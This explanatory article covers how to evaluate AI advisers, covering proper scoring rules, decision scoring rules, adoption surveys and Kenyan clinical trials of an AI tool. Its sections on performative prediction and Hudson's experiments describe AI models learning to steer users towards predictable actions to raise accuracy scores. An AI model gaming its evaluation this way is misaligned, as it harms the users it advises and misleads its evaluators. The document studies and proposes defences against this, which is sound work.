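# How to evaluate AI systems that recommend actions rather than predict outcomes

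## How a recommendation differs from a forecast

Many AI systems now recommend actions, such as moving some savings or seeing a doctor, to people who are free to ignore the advice. Judging such advice is harder than checking whether a prediction came true. Suppose a saver asks a chatbot where to put £20,000 for a year. A bank deposit paying 3% would leave £20,600 for certain. An investment fund that is equally likely to gain 30% or lose 20% would leave either £26,000 or £16,000, an average of £21,000. The chatbot might forecast that the fund has a 50% chance of a gain, or it might recommend buying the fund.

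The 50% is a *forecast*, a probability or set of probabilities that someone assigns to what will happen. "Buy the fund" is a *recommendation*, or advice, which proposes an action to someone who then decides. The *adviser* is the AI system or person that gives the advice, and the *user* is whoever receives it and decides.

### Checking the forecast

A single year cannot show whether 50% was right, since a 50% chance allows for both a rise and a fall, so a tester needs many forecasts. Suppose a tester collects a hundred cases, covering different funds in different years, in which the chatbot gave a 50% chance of a gain. If the forecasts were right, about fifty of the cases should be gains. Seventy gains would be strong evidence against the forecasts, because if the chances really were even and the cases independent, a count that far from fifty would occur less than once in ten thousand tries.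 The test works because the fund rises or falls whether or not the saver buys it. Forecasters have many methods for this kind of checking, and *Forecasting*, a very long review of the field by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), has separate sections on scoring experts, evaluating probabilities and statistical tests of performance.

A chatbot that answered "50%" about every fund would pass the counting test whenever half of all funds rose, even though its answers would not help anyone tell the funds apart. The usual remedy is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, while a 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the fund rises and 0.81 if it falls.

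The Brier score is also *proper*, which means that a forecaster cannot expect a better score by reporting anything other than an honest belief. Suppose a forecaster believes that a gain has a 70% chance, and compare the Brier score with a cruder rule that leaves out the squaring:

| Probability reported | Expected Brier score | Expected score without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
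| 70% (honest) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If they believe the probability is p and report q, their expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. If the errors were not squared, the forecaster would do best by claiming certainty.

### Why "buy the fund" resists the same test

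Suppose the saver takes the advice and the fund falls, leaving £16,000. The adviser knew there was a 50% chance of this, so the loss alone doesn't show that the advice was bad. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) gives the example of a person who sees a forecast of rain and takes an umbrella. That decision wasn't bad just because the day stayed dry. To judge a choice fairly, we have to ask whether it was the best one given the information at the time.

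A hundred cases can test a 50% forecast, because the event should happen in about fifty of them, but no particular number of gains would make "buy the fund" good advice. A fund that either gained 60% or lost 20% would be worth more than the deposit on average even if it lost money six times in ten. Whether the advice was good depends on three things that each need a definition: the sizes of the gains and losses, what they mean to this saver, and what the saver would otherwise have done with the money.

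### The terms, worked through on the saver

*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is to the user. The simplest utility for a saver is the final sum in pounds, and on that measure the fund beats the deposit by £400 on average. A house buyer might need £18,000 at the end of the year and have to pay a £3,000 penalty if the purchase falls through. The forecast for the fund is the same for the buyer, but the fund is worth a different amount to them.

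| | Fund rises | Fund falls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit, either person | £20,600 | £20,600 | £20,600 |
| Fund, saver | £26,000 | £16,000 | £21,000 |
| Fund, house buyer | £26,000 | £13,000 | £19,500 |

A *potential outcome* is what would happen to a given user under a given action, whether or not anyone takes it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, write it as Y(d), the outcome under decision d, and note that nobody ever observes more than one Y(d) for the same person. Savings are an unusually easy case because the fund's price is public, so a year later anyone can work out what the fund would have paid, even if the money went into the deposit. There is no such record of how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it.

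The *baseline* is what the user would have done without the advice, and what would have followed. It can't be worked out from published prices. If the saver would have bought the fund anyway, the advice to buy it was worth nothing, however well the fund did. If the saver would have chosen the deposit, the advice was worth £400 on average, with either a £5,400 gain or a £4,600 loss. If the money would have stayed in a current account paying no interest, the advice was worth £1,000 on average, while advice to open the deposit would have added £600 without risk. Idle money is common. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a report on AI for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), puts the sum held in low-interest accounts at £300 billion.

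Since a chatbot advises many people, an evaluator usually wants to judge its rule for choosing what to recommend. The measure of a rule is its *policy value*, the average utility if everyone took the action that the rule picks. Suppose half of the people who ask are house buyers. Recommending the fund to everyone then has a policy value of £20,250, and recommending the deposit to everyone has one of £20,600. A rule that first asks about house purchases, then recommends the deposit to house buyers and the fund to everyone else, reaches £20,800 without a better forecast of the fund.

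*Regret* is the utility lost by taking one action rather than the best one available. Calculated from the odds before the result is known, regret is £400 for a saver who picks the deposit and £1,100 for a house buyer who picks the fund. Calculated in hindsight after a bad year, regret is £4,600 for a saver who bought the fund, even though the fund was the right choice in advance. Hindsight regret is less misleading when averaged over good and bad years. The saver's average is £2,300 for the fund and £2,700 for the deposit, which gives the same £400 difference.

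### From forecast to recommendation, and back

A recommendation can be calculated from a forecast and a utility. Let p be the chance that the fund gains. For the saver, the fund is worth £16,000 + £10,000 × p on average, which is more than the deposit's £20,600 when p is above 46%, so the recommendation at 50% is to buy the fund. For the house buyer, the fund is worth £13,000 + £13,000 × p and the threshold is about 58%, so the recommendation at 50% is to choose the deposit.

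The reverse step fails. Someone who hears only "buy the fund", and who knows that this user counts in plain pounds, can infer that the adviser put p above 46%. It might have been 47% or 95%. Take three advisers with different beliefs about the fund, whose true chance of a gain is 50%:

| Adviser's belief | Expected Brier score | Advice to the saver | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.2525 | Deposit | £20,600 |
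| 47% | 0.2509 | Fund | £21,000 |
| 95% | 0.4525 | Fund | £21,000 |

The advisers at 45% and 47% make almost the same forecast but give opposite advice, and following the 45% adviser costs the saver £400 on average. The adviser at 95% forecasts very badly but gives the right advice this time. That overconfidence will do harm only in a choice whose threshold lies between 50% and 95%, and an evaluator who sees only recommendations cannot detect it until such a choice comes up.

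Hullman and colleagues give the general result that any rule for scoring decisions can be converted into a proper scoring rule for beliefs, by scoring the action that would be best if the reported probability were correct. For a yes/no choice, all reported probabilities on the same side of a threshold get the same score. No report has a better expected score than the true probability, but many wrong ones score equally well.

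An evaluator must therefore score with the same utility the adviser used. If the chatbot correctly steers the house buyer to the deposit but the evaluator scores in plain pounds, the evaluator will conclude that the chatbot put p below 46% and will mark the advice as a £400 mistake. Studies of people's decisions often have a similar problem. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, of which 39 drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions. Only ten of those 39 gave participants in at least one condition enough information to work out the best decision.

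One forecast has been enough so far only because the deposit is certain. In general, an adviser needs a forecast for each action. Suppose a treatment cuts one patient's risk of relapse from 40% to 38% and another's from 20% to 5%. A forecast of relapse without treatment would give the first patient priority, although the second would benefit more. Liu and colleagues describe a similar real case. Cook County for a time used a chart that recommended supervised release before trial according to a risk score, and the score predicted what defendants would do if released without supervision. It did not predict the effect of supervision on their behaviour, on which the evidence is mixed.

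### What a score for advice has to handle

Three things separate scoring advice from scoring forecasts. One is the user's alternative choice, which made the same recommendation worth £1,000, £400 or nothing.

Another is risk tolerance. A saver who isn't planning to buy a house may still dislike the prospect of losing £4,000 enough to prefer the deposit. For that saver, the fund's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount they value as much as the gamble, is below £20,600.

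The last is timing, meaning when the adviser speaks, when the user acts, and when somebody judges the result. If the saver holds the fund for two years, with the same odds each year, its average lead over the deposit grows from £400 to £832. But the fund now finishes ahead only one time in four, because one good year and one bad year leave £20,800, less than the deposit's £21,218. The advice therefore looks worse over two years than over one to an evaluator who counts how often it "worked", but better to one who averages the money.

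An adviser scored on what happens after its advice may also have an incentive to slant that advice away from what it thinks is best.

### How many people ask AI for advice

Health is the best-documented field. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. It found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason, 25% to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. The last of these is the clearest request for a recommendation. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), from the US health-policy organisation KFF, reports a similar total, 32% over the past year. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports another KFF poll, in which 29% used AI at least monthly for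 health information and advice, up from 17% in 2024.

The shares are smaller for personal finance. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, a survey of 5,026 UK consumers in April 2026, found that 16% use AI for this purpose. Of those, 61% ask it to suggest what they should do, or just under one in ten of all respondents. In the United States, Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, written for the polling firm Gallup, reports that 18% of people who sought financial guidance in the past year used AI tools. Three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so about one adult in seven used AI for it. Use is much more common among younger investors. According to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*, two-thirds of 18-to-40-year-olds who invest or are considering it regularly use AI for help, and 38% would make an investment decision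 based only on its output.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) compiles surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of chatbot users regularly ask for advice on personal matters such as careers and relationships. Most of these figures count requests for information as well as requests for advice, so they are upper bounds on the number of people asking what to do.

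People also don't always follow the recommendations they ask for. The FCA found that between 14% and 25% of UK consumers who used AI to shop for financial products followed its suggestion, depending on the product, and most compared it with other sources. By contrast, in a trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about three-quarters of people who had discussed a personal problem with the chatbot GPT-4o later reported following its advice.

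### Advice and agents

An AI system that tells the saver to buy the fund is an adviser, while one that moves the £20,000 itself is an agent. Mills places the two on a scale of five human roles. An "operator" uses AI as a tool, and a "collaborator" plans and acts together with it. A "consultant", despite the label, receives a comparison and a recommendation from the AI, then decides. An "approver" authorises actions that the AI has prepared, and an "observer" watches while the AI acts within agreed limits. Advice belongs at "consultant". A prepared payment also counts as advice because an approver can still refuse it, though accepting takes one click and refusing means finding something else to do with the money. An observer has no recommendation to accept or refuse. Few people seem to have reached that stage with their finances. Of the UK consumers who use AI for personal finance, 14% give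 it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software, and that access need not include permission to move money.

An evaluator has to measure different things for a system that acts and a system that advises. An agent's choice takes effect every time, so the policy value of its rule is what its users get, whereas advice takes effect only if a person acts on it. Liu and colleagues cite a large pilot in which researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that picked the employment programme with the largest estimated benefit for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so even excellent picks could have done little for the jobseekers.

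## Scoring rules for advice that will be acted on

A developer who pays, ranks or trains an adviser by a score gets more of whatever scores well. This does no harm with forecasts, because honesty scores best under a proper scoring rule. When people act on the advice, however, the usual proper rules can give a bad recommendation the best score, and the rules that avoid this problem reward only a small part of what the adviser knows.

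### From a choice to a score

Hullman and colleagues score a stated probability by the action it leads to. A graph of the saver's average result against the true chance that the fund gains shows why honesty does best under this rule. If the adviser states a probability above 46%, the saver puts the money in the fund, and the average result is a straight line rising from £16,000 to £26,000. If the adviser states a lower probability, the saver chooses the deposit, and the line is flat at £20,600. The two lines cross at a true chance of 46%, so an honest statement always leads the saver to the option with the higher average result, and no other statement can do better on average.

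*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) shows that a very broad class of truthful scores has this shape. For any report, the expected score is a straight line in the true probabilities (a plane if there are more than two outcomes). Honest reports trace the upper edge of all these lines, which is a convex curve that never bends downwards. The saver's choice gives only two lines, which is why many wrong probabilities tied with the right one. The Brier score gives a line for every probability, each touching the curve at one point, so every wrong report has a lower expected score than the honest one.

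A scoring rule can also be converted back into a decision problem. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) sets out a one-to-one match between proper scoring rules with bounded scores and decision problems with bounded payoffs. The Brier score, for example, matches a range of yes/no choices in which acting needlessly loses t, failing to act when the event happens loses 1 − t, and t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Acting is better when the chance of the event is above t, and a user who relies on the forecast loses half the Brier score on average. The adviser who gave a 95% chance to a fund whose true chance was 50% had an expected Brier score of 0.4525, against 0.25 for an honest forecast, so a user who followed that adviser would lose about 0.10 more per choice than one who knew the true odds.

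All of this works because the adviser's statements don't affect the fund's price, which is public. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on rewarding advice given in ordinary language, gives a general score for recommendations in such cases: the value of the recommended action to the user, calculated from an outside record of events. The paper also notes that ordinary proper scoring fails when the user always follows the advice and only the chosen action's result is observed, because the advice then determines which outcome there is to score.

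### How accuracy scores reward bad advice

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a hypothetical company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. Earlier experts have put the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays experts for improving on the previous forecast, but it scores only the forecasts for the investment it makes, because it won't see how the other would have turned out. Robin Hanson proposed markets of this kind in 1999.

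The score is a version of Brier's in which higher is better. It equals twice the probability that the expert gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. If the last expert is honest, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing for spotting the error about solar because the wind forecast has not changed. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company invests in solar. The expert's 1/3 for solar then has an expected score of 5/9, against 3/9 for the earlier 2/3, so the lie earns an expected 2/9. It also cuts the company's chance of a profit from 40% to 33%, and nobody discovers the lie because the company never builds the wind farm.

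A single adviser with no earlier forecast to beat has the same incentive. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, retells an example from Othman and Sandholm's 2010 paper *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*. One action has a 50% chance of a good outcome, another has a 25% chance, and the user takes whichever the adviser rates higher. The score is the logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to the outcome that occurred. An honest adviser has an expected score of −0.69. An adviser who understates the better action's chance as 20% sends the user to the worse one and has an expected score of −0.56, because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. Othman and Sandholm proved that when the user always takes the action that one adviser's forecasts favour, no symmetric score gives that adviser a strict reason to be honest about the best action. A symmetric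 score treats all outcomes alike, regardless of which the user prefers.

*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) gives an example in which an adviser recommends one action and predicts its result. The best action has m equally likely results, and another action is certain to have a bad result. Under the quadratic scoring rule, an honest prediction scores 2/m − m × 1/m² = 1/m for the best action and 2 − 1 = 1 for the bad one. If the best action has ten possible results, the adviser therefore scores ten times as much for recommending the bad action.

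The saver's adviser would do no better under this score. The fund's even odds score ½. The deposit and a current account that pays no interest both score 1, because their results are certain. An adviser who wanted the best score would never recommend the fund, and would have no reason to prefer a deposit paying 3% to an account paying nothing. On the graph, the adviser now chooses the point along the horizontal axis as well as the line, and the Brier curve is highest at the two ends, where the result is certain.

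### Predictions that change what they predict

The same incentive appears without any recommendation whenever people respond to a forecast in ways that change the outcome, which researchers call *performative prediction*. Hudson's examples are inflation forecasts, which change what consumers buy and so change inflation, and crime forecasts, which move police patrols. Strictly proper scores have higher expected values when outcomes are closer to certain, so a forecaster with influence over events gains by making them more predictable, and Hudson notes as an extreme case that a dead person is much easier to predict than a live one.

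One remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each action the user might take. A forecast affects the outcome through the user's response, so a forecast that assumes a particular response can't affect the outcome that way. But the forecaster can still influence which action the user chooses, as the solar-or-wind expert did. The actions also have to be specified in enough detail. Hudson imagines a professor who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. A gloomy forecast could then lead the professor to order something cheap, and so come true.

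An AI system could come to influence outcomes in ways that improve its score, even if nobody intended it. A model might search through possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. Developers or customers might keep the models that score well, some of which may do so by influencing results. Or a model that learned to be accurate on historical records, which it could not affect, might still be optimizing for accuracy when its predictions can affect outcomes.

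### Testing every action at random

Chen and colleagues showed that honesty about every action is strictly best for an expert only if the user chooses partly at random, with some chance of taking each action, including the bad ones. If two experts disagree only about an action that the user will never take, no result can distinguish them, so the same report is best for both even though it cannot be honest for both.

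The user must also divide each score by the probability of having taken that action. Suppose the company makes the investment that the forecasts favour with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. An honest expert's correction to solar is now tested only one time in ten, but its score is then multiplied by ten, so its expected value is the full 2/9, or 0.22. The expert who falsely claims that wind has no chance also gets 0.22 for solar but loses 0.32 for the claim about wind.

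| Last expert's report | Always invest in the favourite | 90% favourite, 10% other, scores divided |
|---|---|---|
| Honest about both | 0 | 0.22 |
| Claims that wind has no chance | 0.22 | −0.10 |

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. Students will neglect the questions the assistant rarely marks, unless every question has some chance of being marked and the rarely marked ones count for more.

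Here the random choice does the company little harm, lowering its chance of a profit from 40% to 39.3%. With medical treatments the harm could be terrible. Making the random choice rarer reduces the harm but inflates the scores. With a one-in-ten chance the payment for the solar correction is plus or minus 6.7, and with a one-in-a-thousand chance it is plus or minus 667 but is hardly ever made. Hudson objects that people often cannot commit to taking a bad enough action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. In machine learning, tiny probabilities also require enormous amounts of training data.

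### Giving the adviser a share in the result

A user who wants only a recommendation doesn't need the random choices. The *linear rule* pays the adviser c × u, where u is the utility the user ends up with and c is any positive constant. The adviser earns most, on average, by recommending whatever is best for the user. Suppose the saver pays the adviser 1% of any gain over the original £20,000 and collects 1% of any loss. An adviser who recommends the fund earns £60 in a good year and loses £40 in a bad one, or earns £10 on average. With the house buyer, whose result includes the £3,000 penalty, the adviser loses £5 on average by recommending the fund and earns £6 by recommending the deposit.

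Oesterheld and Conitzer ask how much more than this a rule can reward. They call a *decision scoring rule* proper if recommending the user's best action and honestly predicting its result maximizes the adviser's expected score. In their simplest example beyond the linear rule, the adviser also states a value m for the expected utility of the recommended action. The score is m × y − m²/2, where y is the utility obtained. The last column below applies this rule to an adviser who honestly states the saver's average gain, with gains measured in thousands of pounds.

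| Recommendation | Average gain | Expected accuracy score | Expected pay from a 1% share | Expected m × y − m²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current account | £0 | 1 | £0 | 0 |
| Deposit | £600 | 1 | £6 | 0.18 |
| Fund | £1,000 | 0.5 | £10 | 0.50 |

Stating m is in effect buying m shares in the saver's gain. Each share pays y, and the price of the next share equals the number already bought, so m shares cost m²/2 in total. An adviser who believes a share is worth 1 keeps buying until the price reaches 1, and so reveals that belief. For the fund, stating 2 would have an expected score of 0 and stating ½ would have 0.375, both lower than the 0.5 expected from stating 1.

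Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some edge cases, every proper decision scoring rule amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the user's result. The share prices do not depend on the action, and the adviser can never hold a negative number of shares. Such a rule can strictly reward the adviser for recommending the best action and honestly reporting its expected utility, but not for reporting anything else about the action's results.

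Suppose a rule gave an honest adviser a higher expected score for recommending a predictable action than for recommending an uncertain one with the same expected utility. If the uncertain action then improved by a penny, it would be the better choice, but the adviser would still score higher by recommending the predictable one, so the rule would not be proper. An honest adviser's expected score must therefore depend only on expected utility. It is the same for every set of odds under which an action would gain £1,000 on average, so Frongillo and Kash's curve is flat across that whole region. The line for any one report never rises above the curve, and it touches the curve at the odds that the report describes. A straight line that touches a flat stretch in the middle without rising above it must run along it. So every report with the right average has the same expected score, whether or not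 it is true.

The scoring rule gives an adviser no reason to describe risk correctly, which is a serious gap for someone who cares about risk. An adviser who knows that the fund has an even chance of gaining £6,000 or losing £4,000 could describe it as 80% likely to gain £1,000, with a 10% chance of each extreme. The average is still £1,000, so the expected score is the same, but the saver now believes that the chance of a loss is 10% when it is 50%. If the saver minds losses, the utility in the rule has to reflect that, which gives the adviser a reason to recommend something else but still no reason to describe the risk correctly.

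An ordinary Brier score works for the adviser's probabilities of facts that the advice cannot change. For example, Oesterheld and Conitzer allow the user to learn something privately, such as whether a house purchase will go ahead. The adviser recommends an action for each case and gives the probability of each case.

Chen and colleagues found that a scoring rule can reward the best recommendation when a convex function can represent the user's ranking of gambles. This is true of anyone who maximises average utility. No such rule exists for a user who would rather toss a coin between two actions than take either one.

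Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the same limits generally apply with several advisers. No adviser may hold a stake that pays off when the user does badly, which rules out the short-selling that financial markets allow. The user also cannot pay advisers according to how far they changed the user's mind, so an adviser with nothing to add still collects on its shares. When one adviser's recommendation is final, however, that adviser can take a share of the result, and a second adviser, who has no influence over the action, can be paid by Brier score for predicting the result.

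### Advisers with their own interest in the choice

So far we have assumed that the adviser cares only about the score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a mayor who plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is too high. The forecaster has a connection to the hall's owner, and so has an interest in the rental. Without that interest, an ordinary proper score would reward an honest forecast, because the weather can be observed whatever the mayor does.

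Suppose the mayor switches to the hall when the forecast reaches 40%, the hall's owner pays the forecaster £100 for the booking, and the mayor pays the forecaster a fee of £100 × (1 − Brier score). A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% loses only about £1 of the expected fee by reporting just over 40%, and gains £100 from the owner. Boutilier's remedy is a *compensation rule*, a proper score minus whatever the adviser gains from the decision. Here the mayor deducts £100 from the fee whenever she rents the hall, so the forecaster's total payment depends only on accuracy. She doesn't have to reveal her threshold, as long as she promises the deduction.

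Boutilier proves that every proper compensation rule has this form, but an adviser may refuse to work under such a rule. If the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 60%, the expected fee is £76, and the £100 deduction leaves an expected loss of £24. A forecaster who expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway would do better to refuse to forecast. Adding £25 to every fee solves this in the example. In general, the cost of keeping an adviser grows with the size of the conflict of interest, so Boutilier recommends choosing experts whose interests are small or already match the user's.

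The rule also requires the mayor to know what the forecaster stands to gain. Boutilier shows that a small error about this does limited damage. If she knows the owner's payment to within £1, the forecaster can gain no more than £1 by lying, and with this fee a lie of more than ten percentage points would cost the forecaster more than that. A smaller lie can change her decision only when the forecast is near the threshold, where she has little to lose from choosing wrongly. Similarly, an evaluator of a chatbot whose operator earns commission on some of the products it recommends would have to learn the commissions and deduct them.

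### Setting two predictors against each other

Hudson avoids the problem by scoring two or more predictors against each other. Each one gives a forecast for every action, and the user acts on the most optimistic forecast for each. A predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. The scores add up to zero, so if everyone's accuracy rises because the user moves to a more predictable action, no one's score improves. In the solar-or-wind case, suppose both advisers believe the chance of a profit is 1/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind.

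| Adviser A reports | Adviser B reports | Company invests in | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | Honestly | Wind | 0 | 0 |
| Wind has no chance | Honestly | Wind | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| Wind has no chance | Wind has no chance | Solar | 0 | 0 |
| Solar has 2/3 | Honestly | Solar | −0.22 | 0.22 |

If both advisers lie about wind, the company makes the wrong choice, but either could gain 0.32 by switching to the truth, so the joint lie is not stable. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no predictor gains by changing its report alone, the user takes the best action and all the predictors are honest about it. They have no incentive to lie about the other actions, but no strict incentive to be honest about them either. Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule that achieves this must be zero-sum.

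Unlike the linear rule, this method doesn't require anyone to put a number on the user's utility. It also scores the full forecast for the chosen action, so it covers the saver's risk of loss. However, the theorems assume that all the predictors have the same information. If adviser B honestly but wrongly believes that solar has a 2/3 chance of a profit, the company takes the optimistic forecast, invests in solar, and has a 33% chance of a profit instead of the 40% that wind would have given. Adviser A, who was right, wins the 0.22, but only after the company has invested in solar.

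The user also has to compare sets of forecasts, which may be very long. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) look for a way to get advisers to list only the outcomes that matter. In their example, a user must decide whether to replace a software system. The system could exceed its performance target, meet it, fail in a minor way or fail in a major way, and the user values these outcomes at 10, 9, 5 and 0.

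| Outcomes the adviser lists | Value of old system | Value of new system | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 7.60 | 7.45 | Old |
| Two successes merged | 7.90 | 7.38 | Old |
| Two failures merged | 7.10 | 7.83 | New |

Merging the successes does no harm, but merging the failures hides the new system's greater risk of a major failure. No score can reliably get one adviser to supply the right list. The adviser will give the shortest possible list when it is enough only if that list scores best, but then the adviser can give it every time. Hudson and colleagues show that two advisers can solve this problem. The second may split any item on the first one's list, and if the split changes the user's decision, the second gains and the first loses. They tried this with language models that propose unit tests, which are small automatic checks on a program. The aim was to find a few tests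 that would let a weaker model judge which of two programs was better. The method worked both as an instruction in the prompt and as a training reward.

### When the assumptions fail

A share in the result gives the adviser the right incentive only if the user follows the advice. If eight in ten savers would follow advice to open the deposit but only three in ten would follow advice to buy the fund, with the rest leaving their money idle, the adviser earns more by recommending the deposit even though the fund is better.

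The evaluator also has to be able to observe the user's utility. An evaluator who instead pays the house buyer's adviser 1% of the money gained gives them £10 on average for recommending the fund and £6 for the deposit, even though the deposit is better for the buyer. A patient's quality of life is harder to measure than a bank balance. Asking users how satisfied they are gives the adviser a reason to influence the answer, and Hudson warns that an outcome can change what people value or how honestly they can report it.

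Finally, evaluators may learn very little from scoring one case with a proper rule, because the swing between earning £60 and losing £40 on the fund is much larger than the £4 average difference between recommending the fund and recommending the deposit. The swing can also distort the advice. Most of these proofs assume an adviser who cares only about the average reward, but a nervous adviser might recommend the deposit to avoid risking a £40 loss. Chen and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable where the rewards are fairly small, and a smaller share gives the same incentive with less at risk.

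### Ranking and training an adviser

If every option's result is known, as with published fund prices or test cases with known answers, an evaluator can score all the advice by the result the recommended action would have had, and the adviser cannot influence which outcome counts. If only the chosen action's result is known, the evaluator should either not rank advisers on how accurately they forecast it or have a separate system make the forecasts. Otherwise, advisers who recommend actions with predictable results will tend to rank highest.

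Many rankings subtract a benchmark. This is safe if the benchmark is the same whatever the adviser recommends, such as the return on the deposit, but not if it is what people expected of the recommended action. If analysts expected the fund to gain £1,200 and its true average is £1,000, advice to buy it scores −£200 on average, while the deposit, which returns what they expected, scores zero. The solar-or-wind expert exploited a benchmark based on expectations.

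A leaderboard that rewards only first place can also spoil a proper score. Suppose ten advisers recommend the deposit and an eleventh wants to finish first. A fund with a 40% chance of gaining 30% and a 60% chance of losing 20% leaves £20,000 on average, which is worse than the deposit. But recommending the fund gives the eleventh adviser a 40% chance of finishing first alone, while recommending the deposit would only tie them with the other ten.

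In training, the reward can be a share of the result or an accuracy score with random tests. Random tests are much easier to accept in simulation, where a bad choice hurts nobody. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated several agents that learned from strictly proper decision scores. Each agent held part of the information needed to choose well, and the scores gave them a reason to share it.

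In Hudson's experiments, a model rewarded for plain accuracy learned to steer a simulated user towards predictable actions. The user had random preferences and chose among eight actions according to the model's forecasts. As training went on, steering made the model more accurate about the actions the user took, but its accuracy across all eight fell sharply after an early rise, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the user's results both kept rising. Hudson then retrained a model that had already learned to steer. A zero-sum reward based on two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced the steering faster, and by more, than removing the incentive to steer.

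## Judging advice by expert review, guidelines and user ratings

Evaluators who score advice by its results have to wait for those results and learn little from any one of them, because good advice can turn out badly. They can instead judge its *process quality*, which is how good the advice was given what could be known at the time. For example, a reviewer who knows a fund's odds and a saver's plans can quickly work out whether buying the fund was the better choice, without waiting to see how it performs.

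The information an adviser could have had includes what it could have learned by asking. Suppose two chatbots both tell the saver to buy the fund, but only one first asks whether the saver is about to buy a house. The saver ends up with the same money either way, but the chatbot that didn't ask will also recommend the fund to house buyers, who would do better with the savings deposit. A reviewer can spot the missing question in one conversation, while comparing results could take many years because everyone who buys the fund in a given year gets the same return.

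Review also needs no follow-up, so an evaluator can finish it before the advice reaches anyone. Its weakness is that it depends on somebody's idea of good advice, which may come from an expert, a published guideline, another AI model or the user. Most of the evidence on whether such judgements predict real benefit comes from medicine.

### How physicians rated an AI tool in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic medical record. When a clinician moves on from a field such as the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the notes so far and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and red opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge. AI Consult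 only advises, and the clinician can leave the plan unchanged even after a red warning.

In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups over 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, reviewed the notes from 5,666 of these visits. They scored the history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5 using a *rubric*, a written scale that describes what earns each score. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

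Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Errors were common in both groups, with treatment errors in about 57 of every 100 visits without the tool and about 49 with it.

Physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Two physicians rated each of 1,387 visits, and their agreement on treatment errors had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This means they agreed on whether there was an error about 61% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Such disagreement makes a difference between the groups harder to detect but doesn't favour either group.

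A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who examines patients in the same way but writes more down would get a better score, so part of the improvement may be in the record-keeping.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits, and fewer than four in ten answered. Of those who did, 3.8% in the tool group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters.

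### Did better ratings mean better results?

A more rigorous test of patient outcomes, using essentially the same tool, followed within days. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted without knowing which group each patient was in.

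On process quality, the trial confirmed the earlier study. Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a good rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool, for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. (The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

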